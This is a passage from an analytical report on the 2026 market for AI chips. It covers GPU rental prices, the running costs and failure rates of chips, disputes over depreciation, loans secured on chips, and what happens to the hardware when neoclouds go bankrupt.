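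Companies that sell computing deny that customers are leaving. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that neoclouds were short of capital, not customers. Nebius, a neocloud, expected to sell everything it brings online in 2027. The co-chief executive of Iren, another neocloud, said customers were asking for several times more than it could supply that year. All three companies have a financial interest in being believed. Demand was growing more slowly than before, however. Anthropic's revenue rose 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but it may not last.

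In July 2026 Meta announced that it would rent out much of its AI infrastructure, which its own models had left unused, and shares in neoclouds fell. In *The Adolescence of AI*, the investment firm Stonepeak, which owns infrastructure and so has a stake in the outcome, took the news as a sign that the market was maturing. SpaceX is an encouraging precedent, since it rents computing power to Anthropic, Google and others, and its AI unit's quarterly revenue rose ninefold in a year to $7.6 billion. While computing power is scarce, a company with idle capacity can find others to rent it. If computing power were plentiful, a company that both builds and rents out chips would be an awkward competitor for neoclouds, because it can afford to rent them out for little more than they cost to run. Microsoft is cutting the number of neoclouds it buys from and building more of its own capacity, Waters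 reports from CNBC. This could take customers from neoclouds even if the use of AI doesn't fall.

### What the price measures show

H100 rents have already fallen 58% without a bust. The index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* averaged $6.62 per GPU-hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025. One-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected rents to fall further as Blackwell chips arrived. By March, providers had no chips left to rent by the hour, and customers were renewing H100 contracts, some until 2028, at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

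Several measures of the H100's hourly rental price differ by more than a dollar. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two of them from the same week of October 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) collects the prices that 75 providers advertise.

| Measure | What it counts | H100 price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | Monthly survey of over 100 providers, buyers and sellers | $1.70 in October 2025; $2.35 in March 2026 |
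| SemiAnalysis, composite index | Hourly prices from clouds and marketplaces, combined with the survey | $2.84 in October 2025; $2.80 in March 2026 |
| EconoTimes, transactions | Neocloud deals | $2.74 in mid-October 2026 |
| EconoTimes, advertised rates | Median of 36 listings from 34 providers | $3.53 in the same week |
| Sarı, reserved | Median advertised price for customers who commit to a period | $3.26 in early November 2026 |
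| Sarı, on demand | Median advertised price with no commitment | $3.92 in November 2026 |

Hourly rental prices include a charge for the risk that the chip will sit empty, because the customer can leave at any time. Advertised prices also run high because large customers privately negotiate lower ones. A median across providers gives a small company with a few dozen chips the same weight as Microsoft. On 5 November, hourly rates for Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, ran from $2.09 at a small provider called Beam to $13.78 on Microsoft's cloud.

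Between October 2025 and March 2026, the contract price rose 38% and the composite index fell 1%. The index gives the most weight to hyperscalers, and providers seldom change their hourly prices. When customers rent every chip, the hourly price doesn't change and none are available, as happened in February 2026. In a glut, chips would probably sit idle and contracts would get cheaper for some time before advertised prices moved. The contract figures are also approximate. The $2.35 price is the middle of a range from $2.00 to $2.70 that covers only the central half of the quotes, and SemiAnalysis, which sells price data and helps customers find chips, has a commercial interest in the market it measures.

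Obsolescence does eventually lower the price of older chips. Sarı's median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. These comparisons are rough because the providers in each group changed over the two years.

The first signs of a general fall in rents for newer chips came in November 2026. An executive at a company that serves AI models told The Information that multi-year rents on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40% within weeks, NOWnews reports. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, said he had signed three- to five-year leases on Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average. Hourly rents for the B200, another Blackwell chip, fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to an index by the price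 tracker Ornn. At one trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies offering capacity they had already agreed to rent, so cheap supply can come from tenants as well as owners.

The evidence on long contracts deserves more weight than the hourly index, but it comes from two buyers, who gain if sellers think prices are falling. SemiAnalysis found a smaller decline of 10% that month for contracts on B300 and GB300 chips, according to tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. Musk, who owns large, well-connected clusters, replied that these were becoming much more expensive and that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, for jobs in which network speed matters less, were getting cheaper. If he is right, the chips getting cheaper are the ones least suited to pretraining a large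 model.

### Chips without customers in Southeast Asia

The clearest case of stranded AI chips in 2026 arose because an American rule took customers away from data centres. Companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia had filled data centres with Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese firms that American export controls stop from buying the chips. On 16 November the United States announced that companies in these countries and Brazil would need a licence to buy advanced American chips, and that data centres anywhere would need one to keep renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already renting to Chinese customers have a 90-day grace period that ends in mid-February 2027.

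Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report carried by CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and an executive at one cloud company complained of having no guidance on how to apply for a licence. Nvidia may sell the undelivered servers elsewhere, which would add to supply in countries where chip rents were already softening.

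Some owners no longer had a use for chips they had bought for data centres that planned to serve Chinese customers. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that an unusual number of sellers were approaching buyers and that one had given the new rule as its reason, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. The offers included thousands of B300s. Other owners kept their chips and looked for new tenants, which need not involve moving them. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, said that Asian neoclouds that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to rent their excess capacity to American customers.

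The rule had little effect on rental prices. On Liquid Compute's index, the B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and was still 58% more expensive than a year earlier. Jain said prices began to fall in October, before the rule, so it can't account for the whole decline. He is building an exchange for trading computing power, which gains from attention to its prices. Chinese developers still want the chips, but the rule bars owners from serving them, so the surplus exists only for customers the owners may serve.

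Lenders reacted more strongly than the rental market. Data-centre companies in Asia-Pacific have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often against contracts with Chinese customers and sometimes against the chips, according to Bloomberg figures in *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'* (The Business Times). *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, reports that lenders were delaying a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve TikTok's owner, ByteDance. One bank refused a $372 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that serves the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and several were reconsidering $480 million in financing for Aolani, a Singaporean neocloud that planned to rent chips to ByteDance. *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) reports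 that by 4 December lenders were asking borrowers to prove they held American export licences before drawing money to buy chips.

Some loan terms would turn the loss of a customer into a debt crisis. GMI Cloud was seeking $300 million for chips in Thailand that would serve Tencent, another large Chinese technology company. Under one proposed condition, GMI would have to repay the whole loan early if the United States put Tencent on a particular list of restricted companies. GMI would then lose its customer just as the full loan came due, and its lenders could end up with unrented chips. They would have more reason to accept a low price than an owner who could wait for a new customer.

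## What used AI chips cost to run, and how fast they lose value

The price an owner paid for an AI chip has no bearing on whether to keep it running. Suppose one company paid $30,000 each for its H100s in 2023 and another paid $5,000 each for identical chips at a bankruptcy sale. The first company is more likely to go bankrupt, but both gain from renting out their chips as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity, space and upkeep. Both therefore switch them off at the same rental price.

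### The running-cost floor

The lowest rent worth accepting is the chip's hourly running cost divided by the share of hours its owner can sell:

floor = (power draw × cooling overhead × electricity price + space + staff + repairs) ÷ share of hours sold

An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including up to 0.7 for the chip itself and the rest for its share of the server's processors, memory and fans. Cooling might add 30%, bringing the total to 1.7 kilowatts, which costs $0.14 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If staff cost $0.05 per chip-hour, enough to employ three or four engineers for 1,000 chips, and repairs cost $0.03, the total is $0.22 per chip-hour, excluding space.

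The cost of space is harder to pin down. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the cash cost of running an A100, Nvidia's 2020 chip, at about $0.40 an hour, made up of $0.05 for power and $0.36 for colocation (space in someone else's data centre). He uses the same $0.40 for an H100, which is too low because $0.05 covers an H100's power only at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. He also charges the $0.40 only for the hours he assumes the chip is rented, 70% of the year, although the data centre bills for every hour. With his colocation figure and 8-cent power, the floor for an H100 is $0.58 an hour if customers rent it all the time and $0.82 if they rent it 70% of the time.

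An owner with its own building has already paid for the space, so running the chips is worthwhile at much lower computing prices. The same is true of a tenant with years left on a lease, until the lease comes up for renewal.

| H100 floor per GPU-hour | Power at 5 cents | Power at 8 cents | Power at 15 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space already paid for, every hour sold | $0.16 | $0.22 | $0.33 |
| Space already paid for, 70% of hours sold | $0.24 | $0.31 | $0.48 |
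| Space at $0.36, every hour sold | $0.52 | $0.58 | $0.69 |
| Space at $0.36, 70% of hours sold | $0.75 | $0.82 | $0.99 |

A fair middle value is $0.40. It fits an owner who sells every hour, buys power at 8 cents and pays half of Zeoli's price for space. It is probably too high for the bottom of a glut, because the owners with the lowest costs switch off last and landlords with empty halls would also cut their prices. Rents could approach $0.25 if the surplus were large enough, but they would stop falling sooner if enough high-cost owners switched off their chips first.

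The floor is higher when power is scarce, because running an old chip uses power that could run a new one. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the floor as the poor alternative of leaving a powered rack unused, but that alternative is poor only while nobody else wants the rack's power.

### How often chips break

*Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) traces the most often quoted GPU failure rate, 9% a year, to Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops, and faults in the chips' memory caused 72. Counting each of those 220 stops as one failed chip gives a failure rate of 1.3% over 54 days, or 9% a year. Doctorow's claim that heavy use can destroy a GPU in 54 days probably comes from the same report, since the run lasted 54 days.

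Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions, not dead chips. After most memory errors, the chip replaces the bad row with a spare and works again once restarted. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Some of the remaining failures needed only a hardware reset.

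The best data on how often AI chips need replacing comes from Delta, a supercomputer run by the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) found that Delta's operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days, or about 0.4% a year, and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.8% a year. With only two H100s replaced, the true H100 rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's H100s were busy only 41% of the time on average and had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip as the A100s.

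Evidence from more heavily used machines points the same way, though mostly for older and cooler chips. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, Nvidia's generation before the A100, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit memory error, Zeoli reports. France's Jean Zay supercomputer uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years, then moves them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues bought 128 second-hand V100s, discarded any that failed a stress test, and ran the cluster for a year. They replaced one GPU, two network cards and five ordinary processors.

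*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports much higher hardware failure rates, 2 to 5% a month, in IBM's AI clusters. If those rates count whole servers, each with eight chips and many other parts, the rate per chip would be far lower.

Failures are a bigger problem for a large training job than for the chips' owner, because one fault can stop thousands of chips. Operators do get better at handling them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. The rate for Meta's earlier Llama 3 run works out to about 3.8, assuming eight chips to a server. A used H100 cost about $18,500 in March 2026, according to Cao and colleagues, so an owner who only rents chips out would pay less than $0.02 per GPU-hour for wear if 0.8% of the chips had to be replaced each year.

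Cloud companies have generally retired chips that still worked. By Zeoli's count, Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after that chip's launch, Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, and both had dropped the older K80 after about seven. Nvidia also stops supporting old chips in new versions of CUDA, the software most AI programs rely on, and dropped the V100 in August 2025. Owners can keep using older versions, but new models may not run on them.

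### When a newer chip makes an old one worthless

A working chip is obsolete once it earns less than it costs to run, which can happen long before it stops doing useful work. *Depreciation* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog, applies this test to Bitcoin mining machines. The machines produced coins for about 16 quarters, but by one estimate, after five quarters the coins were worth less than the electricity used to mine them.

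AI chips have become more efficient with each generation, but they have improved less than mining machines did. The table compares four generations using Nvidia's ratings and Cao and colleagues' calculations of the electricity needed to run two sizes of Meta's Llama model.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second, per watt | Electricity per token, 8-billion-parameter model (B200 = 1) | Electricity per token, 70-billion-parameter model (B200 = 1) | Price per chip, March 2026 |
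|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 41 | $60 used |
| A100 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | $5,800 used |
| H100 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | $18,500 used |
| B200 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | $75,000 new, with its share of the server |

The V100 does badly on the larger model because it has only 16 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers had to spread the model over as many as 80 chips. The H100 uses only 30 to 50% more electricity than the B200 for the same output. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that the B200 produced about a third more dollar value per unit of energy than the H100 on a 27-billion-parameter model, though the margins of error overlap. The gap could be wider for larger models. SemiAnalysis says these models run best on Nvidia's newest racks, but that an H100 can still be the best value for training.

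An old chip is worth replacing when a new one can do the same work for less than the old chip's running cost, even after counting the new chip's purchase price. A B200 bought for $75,000 costs $1.71 an hour over five years. Running it in a hall that is already paid for adds perhaps $0.30, so the full cost is about $2.00 an hour before interest or profit. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the B200 was about twice as fast as the H100, though part of that lead may come from the newer software they ran on it. The work an H100 does in an hour therefore costs about $1.00 on a new B200, compared with $0.22 on an existing H100 in the same kind of hall. The B200 would have to be about nine times as fast as the H100, or much cheaper, to make the H100 worth replacing.

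The V100 has already reached that point for the larger model. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at American power prices, it uses $0.20 of electricity per million tokens, while the total cost of a new B200, spread over three years, is $0.18 per million tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the V100 is still far cheaper than any newer chip.

A glut would make the comparison worse for old chips, because owners of stranded new chips don't need to recover what they paid for them. They could rent out a B200 for as little as its running cost of $0.30 an hour. That is about $0.15 for the work an H100 does in an hour, compared with the H100's running cost of $0.22. If there were enough idle B200s to meet demand, their owners could undercut every H100, and the oldest chips would be switched off first.

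### How long the accounts say a chip lasts

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, so assuming a longer life raises this year's profit. In late 2025 Michael Burry wrote that cloud companies were understating this yearly cost, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". *Tech Investor Michael Burry Alleges Accounting Irregularities at Hyperscalers* reports his argument that the companies had been extending the lives they assumed even though Nvidia's chips have product cycles of two to three years. According to the National Law Review, he estimated that more realistic lives would cut reported earnings by over $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

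The companies did extend those lives. Microsoft lengthened them from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet adopted six in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in January 2025. Meta's change reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). Amazon then cut the life of some equipment back to five years.

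Nvidia sent analysts a seven-page memo that named Burry and argued that its A100s from 2020 were still in heavy use, according to *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*. In March 2025, while promoting Blackwell, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that once it shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the H100's generation. But in autumn 2026 he said that what people once took for a four-year cycle was probably eight years or more, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*.

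Burry is wrong to treat a product cycle as a useful life, since an old chip can keep earning money after a new model goes on sale. The 2026 market is also evidence against his view. H100 rents rose. CoreWeave also signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Second-hand prices held up too. *CEO-DC* (2025) gives the H100's release price as $33,000, so the used price of $18,500 was 56% of it after about three years. A six-year depreciation schedule would put it at 50% by then, and a three-year schedule at zero. The larger-memory A100 still sold for 31% of its release price after nearly six years.

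Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, found that every chip it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than six-year depreciation would predict, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives the same figures as price rises since January, so one of the two articles misread the data. Both report that even A100 rents rose.

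All of this evidence comes from a shortage, when almost any chip can be rented out. Rents on chips four to six years old, at a time when new ones are easy to buy, would settle the dispute. The A100 is a partial test. Amazon rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58. That is a fall of about 18% a year, but the rent was still about three times Zeoli's running cost. Better evidence would be the utilisation of chips by age, which the large cloud companies must know for their own fleets, and the prices lenders get when they sell seized servers. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for cheap open-weight models can keep old chips useful. If so, their rents should hold up when the shortage ends.

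Zeoli thinks that chips earn most of their money early, and that this is a bigger problem than whether they should be depreciated over six years. On his figures, an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after cash costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. At 2026 contract rates, it would earn about $12,000 a year after the third year. Companies usually record $6,667 of depreciation every year, which makes new chips look more profitable than they are and old ones less profitable. While a company's fleet grows quickly, most of its chips are new and its margins look good. Zeoli estimates that when growth stops, margins fall by about ten percentage points even if no chips break and rents don't fall. In a bust, falling rents would reduce margins further, just as lenders were examining the accounts most closely.

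His example also shows why the purchase date matters more than the average life. The H100 bought in 2023 repaid its cost during its second year, so its owner would still be in profit if the rent fell to $1.00 an hour. A $75,000 B200 that rents for $2.00 an hour, the equivalent of $1.00 for an H100, would take nearly eight years to repay its cost at 70% use.

### Which chips can be moved

Single chips are the easiest to ship, but a buyer also needs hardware to run them. The V100s that Cao and colleagues bought fit only special circuit boards, so the researchers also had to find second-hand boards, servers and switches. At March 2026 prices, the 128 chips would cost $7,680 and the complete cluster about $22,000. Cards that plug into an ordinary server are simpler, but most large AI data centres use modules that Nvidia mounts in groups of eight.

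An eight-H100 server is practical to resell because it is air-cooled, can be shipped on a pallet, and contains the fast links between its chips. It draws about 10 kilowatts, too much for an ordinary office circuit but well within what a commercial data centre can supply. Nvidia's newest liquid-cooled racks are harder to resell because they join 72 chips into one machine. Most older data centres could not power or cool one, and taking it apart would lose the links that make it valuable.

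Owners rarely move this equipment after installing it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The firm adds that the loan agreements of CoreWeave, Iren and Nscale forbid selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, so most sales would need a lender's consent or follow a default. Even after a default, a lender may prefer to leave the chips where they are. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under which the lenders can take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster and rent it out until they recover their money. She argues that the cluster's value depends on the engineers who know its faults, and they could leave before the lenders take over.

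### How long cheap computing power could last

A glut would end when demand caught up or owners switched off enough chips. If a surplus had cut H100 rents from $2.50 to $1.00 and nobody added chips, rents would return to $2.50 in a little over two years with demand growing 50% a year, or in five years with demand growing 20%. This assumes an elasticity of demand of 1.

Old chips might not stay in service that long. If H100 rents started at $1.00 and then fell 18% a year, as A100 rents did, they would drop below $0.58 in under three years and below $0.40 in under five. An owner paying Zeoli's price for space would shut the chips down once rents fell below $0.58. An owner who had already paid for the hall could run them for seven years or more, but software support would probably have ended by then. Cloud providers retired earlier chips seven to nine years after launch, which would be 2029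 to 2031 for the H100.

A glut that began in 2027 would therefore probably provide cheap computing power for two to five years, compared with about a decade for surplus fibre. The H100s would leave service first, perhaps before the glut ended, and the Blackwell chips bought in 2025 and 2026 would then supply most of the cheap computing time.

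## Who would get the hardware: a few large buyers or many small ones

When a neocloud defaults, its lenders have the most say over what happens to the chips. Large working clusters would probably go to a few owners, because a cluster loses much of its value when someone takes it apart. Small lots, old servers and chips still in their boxes would go to more buyers. Ownership doesn't determine who can use the chips, since one large owner may rent them to thousands of customers or keep them all for its own work.

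### How a loan against chips works

CoreWeave's loans are the best documented, because American listed companies must publish their important contracts. For each large deal it sets up a separate company that borrows the money, buys the chips and collects the customer's payments. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), a subsidiary called CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC can borrow up to $3.1 billion. DDTL stands for delayed draw term loan, which the borrower takes in stages as it buys equipment.

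*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares seven of these loans. Customers pay into the deal's own account, and the lenders take what they are owed before CoreWeave receives anything. The loans cover 60 to 90% of the cost of the equipment, and CoreWeave has to fund the rest. It also guarantees most of the loans, so those lenders can claim against the parent company if a deal's cash runs out. The main exception is an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, which Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on it, calls the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating.

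The subsidiaries' lenders therefore have first claim on the chips and on what customers pay for them, and holders of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds get what is left. In late November 2026 the chip-backed loans still traded at around face value, although one of the ordinary bonds had fallen to a record low, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. Investors who doubt that CoreWeave will survive evidently still expect its chips and contracts to repay the loans.

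The original lenders included Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, according to a Reuters report on the news site KSL, but they may not be the ones who handle a default. The $3.1 billion loan was the first of its kind that investors can trade, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). If CoreWeave's troubles worsened, banks might sell their shares of the loan to funds that specialise in failing companies. Some of those funds buy loans to take over the business, and others want a quick sale.

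### What lenders can do when payments stop

Lenders gain some control before a default. Under four of the newer loans, a breach of the customer contract serious enough to allow termination stops the deal's spare cash from going to CoreWeave, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Under the $8.5 billion loan, CoreWeave's own bankruptcy does the same. The subsidiary could then keep serving its customer and repaying its lenders while CoreWeave was in court.

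If the borrower itself defaults, American commercial law lets a secured lender take the collateral and sell or lease it in a commercially reasonable way. Where the parent has pledged its shares in the borrower, the lenders can take over the whole subsidiary. This is much easier than collecting servers, because the chips, bank accounts and customer contracts stay in one company and only the owner changes. CoreWeave signed a guarantee and pledge agreement for its lenders' benefit in July 2023. But CoreWeave rents the data halls and employs the engineers, so the new owners would still need its cooperation or a replacement operator.

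Bankruptcy makes seizure harder. As soon as a company files, an automatic stay stops creditors from taking its property. A judge can lift the stay if the collateral is losing value and the company can't compensate the lender, which is a real prospect with chips. Suppose a bankrupt company owns 10,000 H100s worth $18,500 each, and their price falls 18% a year, as A100 rents did. Its lenders lose about $3 million a month while they wait. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, with every hour sold, the chips earn about $15 million a month after running costs, so the company can pay that compensation easily. At $1.00 they earn $4.4 million. If rents fall below about $0.80, they no longer earn enough, and the lenders have a good case for taking them. (A glut would lower the price of the chips too, which would reduce the monthly loss and move that point down somewhat.)

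The Bankruptcy Code generally gives a bankrupt airline 60 days to resume payments on a financed plane or let the lender take it. Congress has not given lenders the same protection for AI chips.

A separate borrowing company doesn't always keep lenders out of the parent's bankruptcy. When the American mall owner General Growth Properties failed in 2009, it also put many of its property subsidiaries into bankruptcy, including some that were paying their loans. Several lenders asked the judge to dismiss the subsidiaries' cases, and the judge refused.

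### Reorganisation, auction and abandoned leases

A large neocloud that failed would probably reorganise under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it negotiates with creditors. Lenders often exchange some of their debt for shares and end up owning the company. Ryan Hoffman of Credit Benchmark told Kulp that he expected a "typical restructuring" with little effect on customers. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee sells the assets and the business normally stops. The engineers leave, and auctioneers sell the servers in whatever lots buyers will take. Small neoclouds are more likely to end this way, because they may not be able to afford to reorganise.

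A company in Chapter 11 can also sell a cluster, or its whole business, under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. It usually finds a first bidder, whose offer sets the minimum price, and then invites higher bids at an auction. Once a judge approves the sale, the buyer normally takes the assets free of the old debts and can take over useful contracts, such as customer agreements. The process often takes two or three months, compared with the almost two years Global Crossing spent in Chapter 11.

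Secured lenders can normally bid the debt they are owed instead of cash, which makes them hard to outbid. The lenders to the neocloud that owed $30 million on 1,000 H100s could bid up to $30 million without spending new money. If they think the running cluster is worth $20 million, a rival has to offer more than that in cash. A university that wants 100 of the chips needs other buyers for the remaining 900, and the combined bids must beat the lenders' bid.

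Bankrupt companies can also drop leases they no longer want. They have 120 days to decide about a building, and the judge can add another 90. The landlord can claim lost future rent, but the Bankruptcy Code caps the claim. If 12 years remain on a lease, the cap is usually a little under two years' rent, and the landlord may recover only a fraction of that. This matters because CoreWeave's leases run for 12 to 15 years, while its long customer contracts run for four or five. A neocloud that had leased too many halls could drop the worst leases fairly cheaply. The landlord would get back a building with a power connection, and any chips inside would have to be moved unless a new operator rented the hall.

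Nobody has much idea what a large AI cluster would fetch at such an auction. McNulty points out that aircraft lenders have certified appraisers, a global registry and decades of second-hand prices, while GPU lenders have a rental index that started in 2024 and a new exchange. Two small sales from 2026 help little. The data-storage company Storj sold Valdi.ai, a marketplace that matches renters with other companies' chips, so the price is a poor guide to the value of hardware. The price of the Bitcoin miner Poolin's sites helps in valuing power connections, but not AI servers.

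One loan gives a rough hint of what lenders think used chips will earn. In August 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against customer contracts that last about three, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. For the last two years the lenders depend on CoreWeave renewing those contracts or finding new customers for old chips. They charged one percentage point more than on the $3.1 billion loan in May, although both loans had the same ratings. Global Data Center Hub treats the extra point as the first market price for a chip's later years, but the figure is rough because the customers and the month also differed. If it is nearly right, lenders in August thought it quite likely that three-year-old chips would find customers.

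### The lenders' right to rent out Colossus

Morgan Stanley arranged the $5 billion Colossus loan in June 2025, at an interest rate of up to 12.5%. If xAI defaulted, the lenders would have the right to rent out the cluster.

Whether this would work depends on rents. Colossus contains several kinds of chip, but for simplicity this estimate treats it as 200,000 H100s, all rented out. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the cluster would earn $3.7 billion a year after running costs, enough to repay $5 billion with 12.5% interest in about 19 months. At $1.00, it would earn about $1.05 billion a year, and interest would take $625 million of that in the first year. Repayment would then take nearly eight years, even if rents never fell further, and many of the chips might not last that long. The right to rent out the cluster would therefore protect lenders much better if xAI failed during a chip shortage than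 during a glut.

For the next cluster, Colossus 2, investors put the chips in a separate company from the start. McNulty describes financing of about $7.5 billion from shareholders, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and $12.5 billion in debt from lenders including the investment firms Apollo and Diameter. The company buys the chips and leases them to xAI, now part of SpaceX, for five years. If xAI stopped paying, the company would still own the chips and would look for another tenant.

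### Why large buyers have the advantage

A cluster is worth more whole than in parts. Suppose an installed H100 rents for $1.00 an hour in its first year under a new owner, the rent falls 18% a year after that, and running costs stay at $0.40 an hour. If customers rent every hour, five years of income is worth about $10,000 today to an investor who wants a 15% return. With a starting rent of $2.50, the same calculation gives about $42,000, more than twice the price of a used H100 in March 2026, though that price excludes the server, the network and the hall. A buyer who moves the chip has to pay for transport, a new hall and a new network before earning the same income, so will bid less.

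Given the market in late 2026, lenders had little reason to break up clusters. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Colette Kress said customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original rate. SemiAnalysis also recorded a rise in contract rents.

Large buyers also have an advantage in power and skilled staff. A thousand H100s need about 1.7 megawatts with cooling, and a company that already runs thousands of them can add more without hiring a new team. A cluster's existing customer may be the best-placed buyer. If Meta's jobs already run on a cluster, Meta can buy it without moving data or testing the network, and it knows more than any other bidder about how well the cluster works.

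Buyers would also need cash. Feeley argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026) that companies with investment-grade ratings and their own power will buy failed neoclouds at a discount, and that grid connections will account for most of what creditors recover. He expects creditors to value the GPUs "like inventory". That seems too pessimistic for the 2026 market, in which old chips kept more than half their price, but it could be right in a glut. His argument about who could afford to bid is stronger. He quotes Elon Musk as saying that SpaceX raised $40 billion of debt for GPUs while lenders were turning neoclouds away. SpaceX would be a natural buyer, so Musk gains if its rivals' lenders lose confidence.

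Industry executives expect only seven to ten of the hundreds of neoclouds to survive, according to a report by The Information cited by Asianet Newsable. Gartner forecasts that about 40 of 200 would remain independent. A few companies like CoreWeave probably own most neocloud chips, so even if 95% of neoclouds failed, the share of chips changing hands could be much smaller. If CoreWeave survived and 190 small rivals failed, ownership would become more concentrated although relatively few chips moved.

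### Nvidia's promise to rent unsold chips

Nvidia could end up controlling many of the spare chips without buying any back. It has promised to buy, until April 2032, the capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) puts the agreement's value at $6.3 billion, which is less than two quarters of CoreWeave's revenue at the autumn 2026 rate. The agreement would help in a mild slump but would cover only a small part of the shortfall in a collapse.

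In July 2026 Nvidia began offering other neoclouds a similar deal, in which it rents back their unused GPUs at a fixed rate (Gioino, 2026, *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was*). Banks lend more readily when they know that idle chips will still earn something. The offer could also keep cheap computing power off the open market. If Nvidia's fixed rate were $1.50 and the market rent fell to $1.00, a neocloud would rent its idle chips to Nvidia instead of cutting its price for everyone else. Nvidia could then use the chips for its own research, rent them out cheaply or leave them idle to protect sales of new ones.

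Bank of America's analysts put Nvidia's financial guarantees at $230 billion in August 2026, according to *Nvidia's AI financing machine may survive Huang, but with less risk appetite* (2026). That is about two quarters of Nvidia's revenue, and $105 billion of the guarantees are for a single data centre in Ohio that OpenAI would lease. Nvidia also announced a $500 billion financing programme with Wall Street firms and offered to guarantee up to a quarter of it, but Mint's *Wall Street pledged to mobilize $500 billion for Nvidia* reported in November that the firms had not yet put up any money.

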